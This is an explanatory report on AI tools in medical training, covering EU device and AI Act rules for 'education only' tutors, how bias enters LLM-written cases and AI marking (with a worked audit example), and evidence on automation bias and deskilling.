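The company also needs clinical evidence for the purposes it claims, which is difficult to produce for a model that will answer almost any question. The burden on a company that acknowledges its tool is meant for doctors to use on patients therefore grows with the range of things the tool can do.

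### "For education only"

It can therefore cost a company less to label a tool "for education only", even if trainees use it on the wards every day. Critics can fairly object that this allows a tool to influence treatment without a clinical evaluation or review by a notified body. A wrong dose can harm a patient even if the company intended the tool for exams. The surveys from Ontario and Grenoble suggest that trainees take general AI tools onto the wards.

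The MDR requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse of a device and, after sale, to look for systematic use outside its intended purpose. These duties apply only to products that already count as devices, so a company that has disclaimed any medical purpose does not have to find out whether doctors are using its tutor to treat patients.

Regulators can reply that a disclaimer is only one piece of evidence. If the company's website quotes a doctor who chose a treatment with the tutor, or its sales staff demonstrate it on a ward, that contradicts the disclaimer. Article 7 of the MDR also prohibits misleading claims about devices, and Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations* stresses that this covers advertising. The British regulator, which is outside the EU system, tells companies that a general statement such as "this is not a medical device" does not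 help if they make or imply medical claims elsewhere. Under Article 4 of the MDR, a member state can ask the Commission to decide whether a product or group of products meets the definition of a medical device.

Makers argue that if actual use decided whether a tool is a medical device, a textbook or search engine would become one as soon as a doctor consulted it at the bedside, and its publisher would have to run clinical studies for uses it never offered. This argument is persuasive for a general chatbot, but less so for a product that a company builds on medical literature and sells to hospitals.

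The regulators' reply works against companies that contradict themselves, but it does little about a company that advertises its tool only for exams. Even if the tool's logs are full of blood results entered at night, probably by staff treating patients, the tool is probably still not a medical device under the BioSemi ruling. Hospitals are better placed to close this gap because they can decide which tools their staff may use for patient care.

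### Using a tool outside its intended purpose

Asking a study tool about a real patient does not make a trainee the tool's manufacturer. But nobody has evaluated the tool for that use, so she has to check the answer against a source the hospital accepts, such as its antibiotic guideline. She should also tell her supervisor where the suggestion came from, because a supervisor who thinks the trainee worked it out may check it less carefully.

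A device's CE mark covers only its intended purpose. If the manufacturer of a skin app tested it only on adults and offers it only for them, the mark does not cover its use on babies. A doctor who uses it on a baby needs a medical reason and cannot rely on the manufacturer's evidence. National law may add restrictions. Germany, for example, requires hospitals to operate devices according to their intended purpose.

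A hospital takes on more responsibility if it makes such use routine. Under Article 16 of the MDR, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market assumes the manufacturer's obligations. This could apply to a hospital that writes the adult skin app into the protocol of its children's ward, or to a school that tells trainees to use the app on children during placements.

A hospital can also become a manufacturer by making its own device. It has probably done so if it gives a general LLM its own instructions for suggesting diagnoses and installs it on the wards. Article 5(5) exempts devices that health institutions make for their own use from most of the rules, including assessment by a notified body. To qualify, the hospital must meet the basic safety requirements, run a quality management system, review its experience with the device, and justify why no equivalent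 product on the market would meet its patients' needs. That justification will be harder to write as more companies sell certified assistants.

The hospital may not transfer an in-house device to another legal entity, so if the university is legally separate, the hospital cannot give its diagnostic assistant to the medical school for use at other hospitals. The school could still use a version intended only for invented cases, because that version would not be a medical device.

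Errors in uncertified tools are also harder to spot. Device manufacturers must report serious incidents to the authorities, who can then see patterns across hospitals. If a study tool gives the same wrong dose to trainees in Lyon, Porto and Kraków, device law does not make anyone responsible for connecting the cases. A hospital that tolerates such tools should at least collect error reports itself.

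### What the AI Act adds

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by one of the laws in Annex I and needs third-party assessment. The MDR is one of those laws. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), AI devices in class IIa and above therefore meet these conditions, while ordinary class I devices and in-house devices do not. The duties for these high-risk systems apply from 2 August 2028.

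The European Commission notes in its draft guidelines that Article 6(1) of the AI Act does not extend device law to new products. An AI tutor that falls outside the MDR because its maker offers it only for study therefore also falls outside Article 6(1). It can still be high-risk under the Act's education list if it marks trainees.

The maker's intention is not the only test under the Act when AI is part of a device. Under the definition as amended in July 2026, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. For example, an infusion pump might have a built-in chatbot that explains the controls to trainees. The chatbot's purpose is user assistance, which the amendment's recitals exclude from safety functions. But if a wrong explanation could lead a trainee to set a dangerous rate, the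 chatbot might still qualify as a safety component.

For a high-risk device, the Act adds requirements specific to AI, including rules on training data, automatic logs and human oversight. The hospital also takes on the deployer's duties, such as following the instructions for use. If a ward assistant both advises on patients and scores the trainee, it can be high-risk on both grounds. The European Union has clarified that the provider must then follow the assessment procedure for devices, which would normally involve an outside body.

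Device makers object that much of this duplicates the MDR. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps detect cancer in tissue samples. Its maker must already prove clinical validity and monitor the product after sale, and the industry association sees no safety gain in a separate procedure for the AI. The association wanted the EU to move devices to Section B of Annex I, where the AI Act's requirements apply only through each sector's own laws. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that AI devices would then keep the high-risk label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations.

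The July amendment moved only machinery to Section B, so medical devices stayed in Section A. However, a new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts (secondary legislation) by 2 August 2027. These can limit AI Act requirements where device law already gives equal or better protection, provided overall protection does not fall. Parliament or the Council can block them. They can apply only to Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so they cannot change the hospital's duties as a deployer under Article 26.

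### The reform of the device rules

The dispute has since moved to a separate proposal. In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed to simplify the MDR, having found that it reduced the availability of devices and held back innovation. The proposal would move devices to Section B after all and change Rule 11 so that some decision software could fall into class I. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* also lists more predictable timelines for notified bodies and an end to fixed five-year recertification cycles among the changes.

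The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. Its version largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in those checks, but its concern is relevant to tools for trainees. A company that moved from exam preparation to advice on minor illnesses might then declare its own compliance, without a notified body checking whether its evidence covers users who are still learning.

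The reform is not yet law, so Rule 11 still applies in its current form and devices remain in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I.

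## How does bias get into AI teaching cases and marking, and how can a school test for it?

No outside body checks most teaching tools before a school buys them, so the school has to look for bias itself. A tool is biased if it portrays or treats people differently because of a trait such as sex, ethnic origin or accent, when neither the medical facts nor the quality of their work justifies the difference. Bias can be unintentional and is rarely visible in a single answer.

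### What the models learned from medical text

If an LLM's training text often mentions anxiety when it describes women with palpitations, the model will tend to do the same. Doctors wrote much of that text, and the care they give can itself be biased. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an emergency department where 60% of women received a painkiller, compared with 67% of men with similar pain scores. It also cites a study in which half of a sample of White medical trainees held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people. Trainees who held these beliefs tended to rate Black patients' pain lower and make less accurate treatment recommendations for them.

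Researchers usually test a model for bias by keeping a case the same and changing only the patient's traits. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a 2025 study in which Omar and colleagues wrote 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each and collected more than 1.7 million answers from nine LLMs. The models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often for patients labelled LGBTQIA+ (an umbrella term for sexual and gender minorities) as for other groups. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. All nine models followed these patterns, although developers have since released newer models.

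In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) took 50 real notes on heart and circulation patients from an American database, made a male and a female version of each, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o list the ten most likely diagnoses 100 times per version. Accuracy differed between the two versions for 11 notes, and was worse for the woman in eight of them and better in three. The largest gap was for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst. GPT-4o ranked the correct diagnosis about sixth on average for the man and ninth for the woman.

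Part of that gap may be justified, because these aneurysms are several times more common in men. Other gaps were too small to matter, such as the average ranks of 3.03 and 3.06 for coronary artery disease. Krieger and colleagues call the effects modest and did not measure any harm to patients. The anxiety result is harder to justify, because in four of the 11 notes GPT-4o ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher for the woman although the symptoms were identical. A trainee who reads many such lists may learn to consider anxiety sooner, and heart disease later, when the patient is a woman.

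### Cases that leave the patient open

A teacher who asks an LLM for "a patient with a heart attack" lets the model choose the patient's sex, age and background. In the first well-known test of these choices, now mostly of historical interest, Zack and colleagues reported in 2024 that OpenAI's GPT-4 made the patient Black 97% of the time when asked for a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* repeats this figure.

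Krieger's team adapted Zack's prompts and had GPT-4 and GPT-4o each write 15,000 cases across 15 heart and circulation conditions. GPT-4 produced too many men for 14 of the conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points compared with American patient data. GPT-4o did so for 11, by an average of 19 points, and produced too many women for the other four. Of GPT-4o's 1,000 heart-attack patients, 927 were men, while the real share is about 61%. A trainee who practised on 20 of these cases would meet one or two women, instead of the eight or so expected at the real rate.

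Newer models did not necessarily do better. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which both work through a problem in text before answering. The two models wrote 36,000 cases across 18 conditions. The share of at least one racial group was more than 20 points off the American statistics in 14 conditions for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1. The figure for GPT-4 was 12, but the comparison is rough because Docking and colleagues took that number from Zack's paper and did not run GPT-4 again. On gender, o3-mini was more than 20 points off in 10 conditions and DeepSeek-R1 in 12, against 12 for GPT-4.

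Developers have replaced these models too, and little published evidence covers how their successors write cases. Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues (2026), in *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, reviewed 72 studies, only two of which used the GPT-5 family. Of the 62 studies that evaluated their cases, eight looked at bias. A school that uses a current model should therefore assume the problem remains until its own count suggests otherwise.

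Docking and colleagues suggest that the models write a typical patient each time instead of sampling from the real range. If 61% of patients are men and a model picks the typical patient every time, every case is about a man. Each case is reasonable by itself, but the collection leaves out women. Expert review, the main check in 56 of the 72 studies, can easily miss this because a cardiologist who reads one case about a man with a heart attack has nothing to correct. To find the bias, somebody has to count the men and women across the whole collection.

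Asking the model to try again may not be enough to correct an unrepresentative mix of patients. Andrew and Montalbano (2025, *Through a Glass Darkly*) asked ChatGPT for cases of five conditions traditionally linked to particular ethnic groups, such as sickle cell anaemia and cystic fibrosis, and then had it revise its own prompts. According to Zouakia and colleagues, the mix of patients changed but still did not match the real one. It is more reliable to choose the patients' traits before the model writes the cases. A school that takes ages and sexes from its hospital's admission table, as in the earlier example of 500 virtual patients, already does this for those two traits.

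### Does forced balance distort real disease patterns?

Teaching cases can mislead trainees about risk if the proportions of men and women differ from those among real patients. Suppose four in five patients with an aortic aneurysm are men, and equal numbers of men and women come to the emergency department with abdominal pain. A man with that pain is then four times as likely as a woman to have an aneurysm. If 95% of the aneurysm teaching cases are men, trainees may learn that he is 19 times as likely, and may miss aneurysms in women. If half are men, trainees may learn that sex makes no difference, and may be too slow to suspect an aneurysm in a man.

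Teaching cases have never matched how often diseases occur. Trainees practise on many rare diseases and few colds because they need to recognise the rare ones, and teachers tell them separately how common each disease is. The same approach works for patients' sex. A school can overrepresent women in aneurysm cases, provided that the discussion afterwards gives the real ratio of women to men.

For most conditions, a school could match its cases to the real pattern of patients and set a minimum for the less common group. Of 20 heart-attack cases, 12 could be men and eight women. Of five aneurysm cases, one should be a woman. Breast cancer in men is so rare that a single case is enough. *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* compares AI patients with census data on age, sex and ethnicity, which suits a general collection of cases. Cases of a single disease should be compared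 with the people who have it.

Ethnic origin is harder, because a real pattern can turn into a rule that excludes people. Sickle cell disease is most common in people of African descent, but it also occurs in Sicily, Greece, the Middle East and India. A trainee who has only seen it in Black patients may not test a Sicilian child.

AI-generated text can also mix real sex differences with stereotypes. Khan and Vaidean (2026), in *GPT-4 improves sex-specificity in cardiovascular patient education but may perpetuate gender biases*, had GPT-4 rewrite seven leaflets on preventing heart disease for a 55-year-old man and a 55-year-old woman. The rewritten leaflets covered sex differences better than the originals, but may also have reinforced ideas about how men and women should behave. A teacher who asks for cases "adapted to women" has to check each difference against a guideline.

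### Virtual patients who act out a type

Even if the school sets every trait, the model still determines how the patient talks and what she understands. *Digital Standardized Patients* warns of stereotyped replies from patients of a particular region, age or level of education. *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025) found that LLMs playing patients matched real people's understanding of discharge instructions less well for women and for people with less education.

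This could mislead a trainee. For example, she might explain how to take a blood thinner to a virtual patient who left school at 15. He repeats the instructions perfectly because the underlying model already has information about blood thinners, so she concludes that her explanation was clear. A real patient with the same schooling might go home and take a double dose after missing one.

AI-written cases can also cover a narrow range of settings. Zouakia and colleagues describe a comparison of five AI platforms that wrote cases about older people. Most cases took place in a hospital or a family doctor's office, and few included LGBTQIA+ patients or the social conditions that affect health. Trainees using these cases would get little practice at visiting patients at home or considering how poor housing affects their health.

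A school can test a case for bias by running it 20 times with a male patient and 20 times with a female one. Teachers compare the transcripts without knowing the patient's sex. They might count how often the patient apologises, mentions stress or volunteers the key symptom. *Digital Standardized Patients* also recommends regular sampling by communication experts, starting with sensitive subjects such as end-of-life care.

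### Weaker answers in some languages

Ali and colleagues (2026) compared what leading LLMs told patients about hip replacement in English and in Spanish. According to Xie and colleagues, the Spanish answers were clinically less reliable. This was a pilot study of a single operation, but the gap could be wider in languages such as Estonian or Maltese, where models have far less text to learn from than in Spanish.

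The newest models seem to have closed much of the gap between languages, at least between English and Chinese. In *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, Cao, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, 36 questions about a hip disease in both languages. Two specialists scored all 432 answers without knowing which model had written them. Clinical accuracy hardly changed with the language, and none of the answers was unsafe. In Chinese, however, ChatGPT gave less practical advice and more often left out minor safety points.

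Translation can also work well. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), doctors and medical interpreters judged that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had translated 100 sets of discharge instructions accurately. The language of teaching cases is more uneven. Zouakia and colleagues report praise for the language of Turkish scenarios, but some Japanese cases contained wrong terms and stray words from other languages.

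A trainee who studies in a smaller language may therefore learn the right diagnosis but get vaguer advice on what to do next. If she uses that advice to draft a leaflet, the patient gets the vaguer version too. A school can check for this by asking its tool the same 30 questions in English and in its teaching language, then having clinicians score both sets of answers against the same guideline. If the English answers are clearly better, trainees need to be told.

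### Marking that reacts to accent, name or style

Studies of AI marking mostly measure whether the AI agrees with teachers on average. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring*, 92 medical students each spoke with a virtual patient for 15 minutes, and DeepSeek-V3 and ten faculty members scored the conversations out of 100. The median score was 93 from the AI and 94 from the faculty, but individual scores differed by 3.1 points on average, and agreement was only moderate, at 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The faculty scores are also an imperfect standard for judging the AI, because differences between examiners accounted for 37% of their residual variation.

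*AI- vs Human-Based Assessment of Medical Interview Transcripts* found that GPT-o1 Pro and GPT-5 Pro matched expert physicians in scoring simulated interviews and were more consistent. It left routine fairness checks to future research. Good average agreement cannot replace these checks, because a tool that took three points from every trainee in a group making up a tenth of the class would lower the class average by only 0.3.

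Unfairness could enter through speech recognition. If a trainee with a strong accent asks "Are you allergic to penicillin?" and the software drops the sentence, she loses the mark for a question she asked. Unfairness could also enter through her name, since an LLM may link it to an ethnic group or a sex.

A trainee's style is the hardest source of bias to remove, because it runs through everything they write or say. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* cites evidence that LLMs can be biased against speakers of African American English even where more open prejudice is absent. European schools would have to test for bias against the accents and dialects of their own trainees. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity* reports that software claiming to detect AI-written text wrongly flagged more than half of the essays by students who were not native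 English speakers. Those students used simpler sentences and a smaller vocabulary, which the detectors treated as signs of AI writing. A student who had not used AI could therefore face a misconduct hearing.

### An audit with 200 transcripts

Suppose a French-speaking school wants to know whether names affect the marks its AI tool gives. It takes 200 transcripts of practice consultations and has the tool mark each one twice, once under the name Claire Martin and once under Yasmina Benali, with nothing else changed. The numbers below are invented.

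| | Passes as Yasmina Benali | Fails as Yasmina Benali | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes as Claire Martin | 140 | 24 | 164 |
| Fails as Claire Martin | 8 | 28 | 36 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

The same work passes 82% of the time under the name Claire and 74% under Yasmina. To judge whether this could be chance, the school can use McNemar's test, which is designed for pairs of yes-or-no results. The test leaves out the 168 transcripts that got the same result under both names, because they do not favour either one. If the name made no difference, the other 32 should split about 16 each way, but 24 passed only as Claire and 8 only as Yasmina.

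The test statistic is the squared difference between the two numbers divided by their sum: (24 − 8)² / (24 + 8) = 256 / 32 = 8. This gives a p-value of about 0.005, meaning that if names had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur in about five audits out of 1,000. The likely size of the gap matters as much, and its 95% confidence interval is about 3 to 13 percentage points.

The school should stop using the tool for any mark that counts and send the supplier the results. Because LLMs often give different answers to the same request, the school should then run the same transcripts twice under one name to see how much the marks vary. If 30 results change, the tool is too inconsistent for pass-or-fail decisions, whether or not it is biased.

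Next, the school should look for the cause. The obvious remedy is to hide names from the tool, which means removing them from the whole transcript as well as the top of the file. Trainees introduce themselves to patients, so "Hello, I'm Yasmina, a medical student" is probably in the first line. The school should then repeat the audit on fresh transcripts, because a fix can work on the 200 that prompted it and fail on others. It should also use several names for each group, to distinguish an effect of one particular name from an effect on everyone with a North African name.

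Hiding names does not prevent bias based on style or accent. To test for style bias, a teacher can rewrite 200 transcripts so that the trainee asks the same questions in simpler or less idiomatic French. To test for accent bias, several speakers can read the same script aloud. If the tool has already marked real exams, human examiners should re-mark them without seeing names, starting with the fails and narrow passes.

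A small audit can easily miss bias and give false reassurance. With 20 transcripts and the same rates, only about three results would change, and even if all three favoured Claire, the p-value would be 0.25. Testing many traits makes false alarms more likely. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, a school that tests ten traits has about a 40% chance of at least one. It should either demand stronger evidence for each trait or repeat any test that raises an alarm.

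The result also applies only to the tool the school tested. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) varied both the model that answered patients and the model that judged the answers, and warns that a significant finding from one combination may not hold for another. The school should therefore repeat the audit whenever the supplier changes the underlying model and not leave the judging to a single LLM.

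Human examiners might do no better on the same test, but they are difficult to test this way because they will recognise transcripts they have already marked. Being easy to test is an advantage of AI marking, though schools benefit from it only if they run the tests.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

A name swap shows only how the tool responds to a name. Real trainees from a minority could still get lower marks than examiners would give them, for reasons that nobody thought to test. To find out, the school has to compare groups of real trainees, which may require data on their ethnic origin, religion or disability. These are special-category data, but sex and age are not, so a school can compare men and women under the ordinary data protection rules.

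Article 4a of the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, lets providers and deployers of AI systems, including schools, use special-category data to find and correct bias, whether or not the system is high-risk. Before the amendment, the Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. The use must be strictly necessary, and the bias must be likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Marks that depend on ethnic origin would seem to qualify. Article 4a does not oblige deployers to look for bias.

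Six conditions apply on top of the GDPR:

| Condition in Article 4a | What it could mean for a school that audits its marking tool |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job | Run the name swap first, and ask for ethnic origin only if a real question remains |
| Technical limits on reuse, and strong security, including pseudonymisation | Replace trainees' names with codes and block copying to other systems |
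| Strict, documented control of access, with duties of confidentiality | Name two analysts who do not grade the trainees |
| No other party receives the data or has access to them | Analyse the data in-house and send the supplier only the findings |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set a deletion date before collecting anything |
| Records explain why these data were strictly necessary and other data were not enough | Write the reasons down before asking trainees |

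The fourth condition may be awkward in practice because it is unclear whether "other parties" includes the school's own processors. It is safer to assume that it does, which means a school without a statistician cannot simply send the file to a consultant.

The data protection authorities, the EDPB and the EDPS, supported the idea in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) but worried about abuse. They objected that the Commission's draft required the use only to be "necessary", and asked for the stricter standard to apply to everyone, which the final text adopts. They also wanted the rule for systems that are not high-risk to cover only bias serious enough to justify using such data. The final text lists the kinds of harm that count but sets no separate threshold for how serious they must be.

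The two authorities also asked for examples. The European Union added one about software that assesses applications for public permits, but none from education. The authorities feared that the draft left it unclear whether looking for bias was a duty or an option, but the final text settles this. They stressed that data protection authorities should be the main supervisors of any such use and that the rest of the GDPR still applies. A school therefore still needs a legal basis under Article 6 and has to tell trainees what it is doing.

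The school also has to obtain the data. Guessing ethnic origin from names would create new sensitive data, much of it wrong. Asking trainees is better, but some will decline, perhaps including those with the most reason to distrust the school.

Small numbers also limit what a school can test. Suppose 12 trainees in a year of 300 belong to one minority and the tool lowers their chance of passing from 82% to 74%. The expected number of passes falls from 9.8 to 8.9, a difference of about one person, which no statistical test could distinguish from chance. The school would struggle to argue that collecting their ethnic origin was strictly necessary if the data could not be used to establish whether the tool was biased. Several schools together could have enough trainees, but they are not allowed to pool the individual records. For small groups, schools will usually get better evidence by swapping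 names, wording and voices.

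## Does relying on AI stop trainees from learning to reason?

An accurate tool that treats every group fairly could still make trainees worse doctors if it does the thinking they need to practise. Surveys show that many students use AI and that some fear depending on it, but *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* warns that such figures are not direct evidence of dependence or impaired reasoning. Better evidence comes from testing what doctors and trainees can do with AI and what they can still do without it.

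### Four problems with different causes

Suppose a trainee asks an LLM why a patient is short of breath, and it suggests pneumonia when the patient has a blood clot in the lung. If she accepts the suggestion, that is automation bias. It affects a single decision and can happen to a doctor who has lost no skill. The usual explanation is that checking takes effort and a fluent answer makes the effort seem unnecessary. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A diagnosis is hard to verify because the trainee may have to work through the whole problem again to find the mistake.

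Deskilling means losing a skill one already had. A doctor who lets software look for abnormalities gets less practice at looking for them, and may pay less attention even when the software is off. This mostly concerns qualified doctors, since beginners have few skills to lose.

Never-skilling means failing to acquire a skill in the first place. If an LLM always produces the list of possible diagnoses, the trainee never practises producing one. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) compares this to learning to drive with the autopilot always on. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, accept that handing routine tasks to AI can free a learner's attention for harder ones, but they are concerned about handing over the reasoning itself.

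"Mis-skilling" means learning something false because the AI made an error or repeated a bias. It can happen to a diligent student who memorises a wrong summary. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites an evaluation in which experts judged 56.0% of GPT-4's descriptions of 184 diseases good enough for teaching, 28.3% partly deficient and 15.8% inadequate. Newer models probably do better, but a student meeting a disease for the first time cannot tell which descriptions are bad.

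Switching off the AI ends automation bias immediately, but it does not help a trainee who never learned to make a diagnosis or who learned to make the wrong one.

### What happened to doctors who used AI for colonoscopy

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality, because doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. The AI in these studies marks suspicious spots on the screen but is not generative, so the studies are only indirect evidence about chatbots.

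*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI at the end of 2021. After the introduction, the date of the examination determined whether AI was on or off. Doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

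The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience, so the study is not direct evidence about trainees.

Even for experienced doctors, the cause is uncertain. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the patients may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed.

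When doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had it, although this difference was not statistically significant. Randomised trials have found that such AI raises detection, so a lower rate even with its help suggests that something besides the doctors' skill had changed. Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that AI looks good in trials partly because doctors in the comparison group have become less attentive. Both explanations could be partly right. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was the same before and after, but these are rare enough that the study could have missed a difference.

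*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian trial that included less experienced doctors. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it, and after its removal. The seven who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before the AI and 39.5% with it.

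After the AI was removed, the less experienced doctors' polyp detection rate was 36.3%. This was higher than before the AI, but the doctors who already had high rates performed most of the examinations in the last phase. After adjusting for this, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before the AI (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The six experienced doctors' rates hardly changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

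The interval is wide enough to include a modest loss or gain, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The trial also had no group that trained without AI for the same period, which matters more for never-skilling. On average, about 17 months passed between these doctors' examinations in the first phase and those in the last, and one might expect doctors early in their careers to improve in that time. They may have already reached the limit of their ability, or the AI may have held them back, but the trial cannot distinguish these possibilities without such a group.

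Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the AI had been removed, while the doctors in the Polish study were still using it on other days. Pedersen's team therefore suggests that deskilling may fade once doctors work without AI again. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

Taishi Okumura and colleagues found no decline over three years in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), which analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at a single centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who had detected many adenomas before the AI arrived kept improving without it, and the others stayed about the same. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the team included developers of the AI and that the study included no beginners. The editorial also mistakenly states that the Polish decline was greatest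 among less experienced doctors, although the Polish study included only experienced ones.

### When the advice is wrong

Randomised trials provide stronger evidence of automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after adjustment. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

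The gap probably overstates the harm in ordinary use. The comparison group received correct advice, so part of the gap may be the benefit of good advice. Real tools make serious errors in fewer than half of cases. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on each. With a tool that makes such an error in one case in 20, the patient in that case would still bear the full loss, but the average loss would be 1.4 points, and correct advice on the other 19 could easily make up for it.

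*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a trial by Teng and colleagues in which 111 students who had not yet started clinical training answered 25 multiple-choice questions. One group worked alone, another read correct AI explanations, and a third read plausible but wrong ones. Students who read the wrong explanations were less accurate than those who worked alone, and the correct explanations did not improve accuracy. Students felt more confident with AI, and those given wrong explanations tended to be confident whether or not their answer was right. On a ward, this misplaced confidence could be worse than the error itself, because doubt prompts trainees to ask a senior doctor.

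Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a real product would have. In another experiment, incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Trainees take advice from senior colleagues all day, so they may defer to the software out of habit.

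A trainee can also read the evidence correctly and still act on the AI's error. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology trainees classified breast images while an LLM gave them wrong estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly, they changed their recommendation for the patient to fit the AI's estimate. An exam that tested only image interpretation would not have detected this.

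Some evidence from real care is reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by specialists whose patients had used a chatbot before the visit with notes by specialists whose patients had not. The researchers could not reliably tell the two sets apart, so there was no sign that the doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. But these specialists saw each patient themselves, and a trainee who has less to compare the assessment with may behave differently.

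### Performance with the tool and after it

To test never-skilling directly, researchers would have some trainees learn with AI for months and others without it, then examine everyone without AI. No such trial seems to exist in medicine. In *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, Monnerat summarises a 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper on never-skilling by Ke and colleagues as a risk model and research agenda, and notes that direct causal evidence in trainees is lacking. The existing trials are shorter, and many test learners only while they have access to AI.

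In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students each diagnosed three written cases. Those who had ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary resources gave the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those with ordinary resources alone. They also did better than the model by itself, so they were not simply copying it. But the trial did not measure whether they could diagnose such cases a month later without the model.

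*Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students* reports a pilot trial in which 44 second-year students prepared for case discussions with and without a chatbot built around their course. With the chatbot, teachers rated the students' preparation 0.71 standard deviations higher and their discussion 0.78 higher. Scores on a delayed knowledge test did not differ significantly. Of the 26 students who commented, 16 said that the chatbot made preparation take longer, and the extra time may explain some of the higher ratings.

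Results are more positive where AI comments on work trainees have already done. *Embracing the Future of Medical Education With Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patients* cites a trial by Brügge and colleagues in which students who received AI feedback after talking to virtual patients made better clinical decisions than those who received none. *GenAI-Supported Virtual Patients in Health Care Education* reviews 15 studies, 11 of which measured learning outcomes, and reports substantial benefits in several. Trainees still have to think of the questions to ask a virtual patient, so such tools may carry less risk than a chatbot that gives them the diagnosis.

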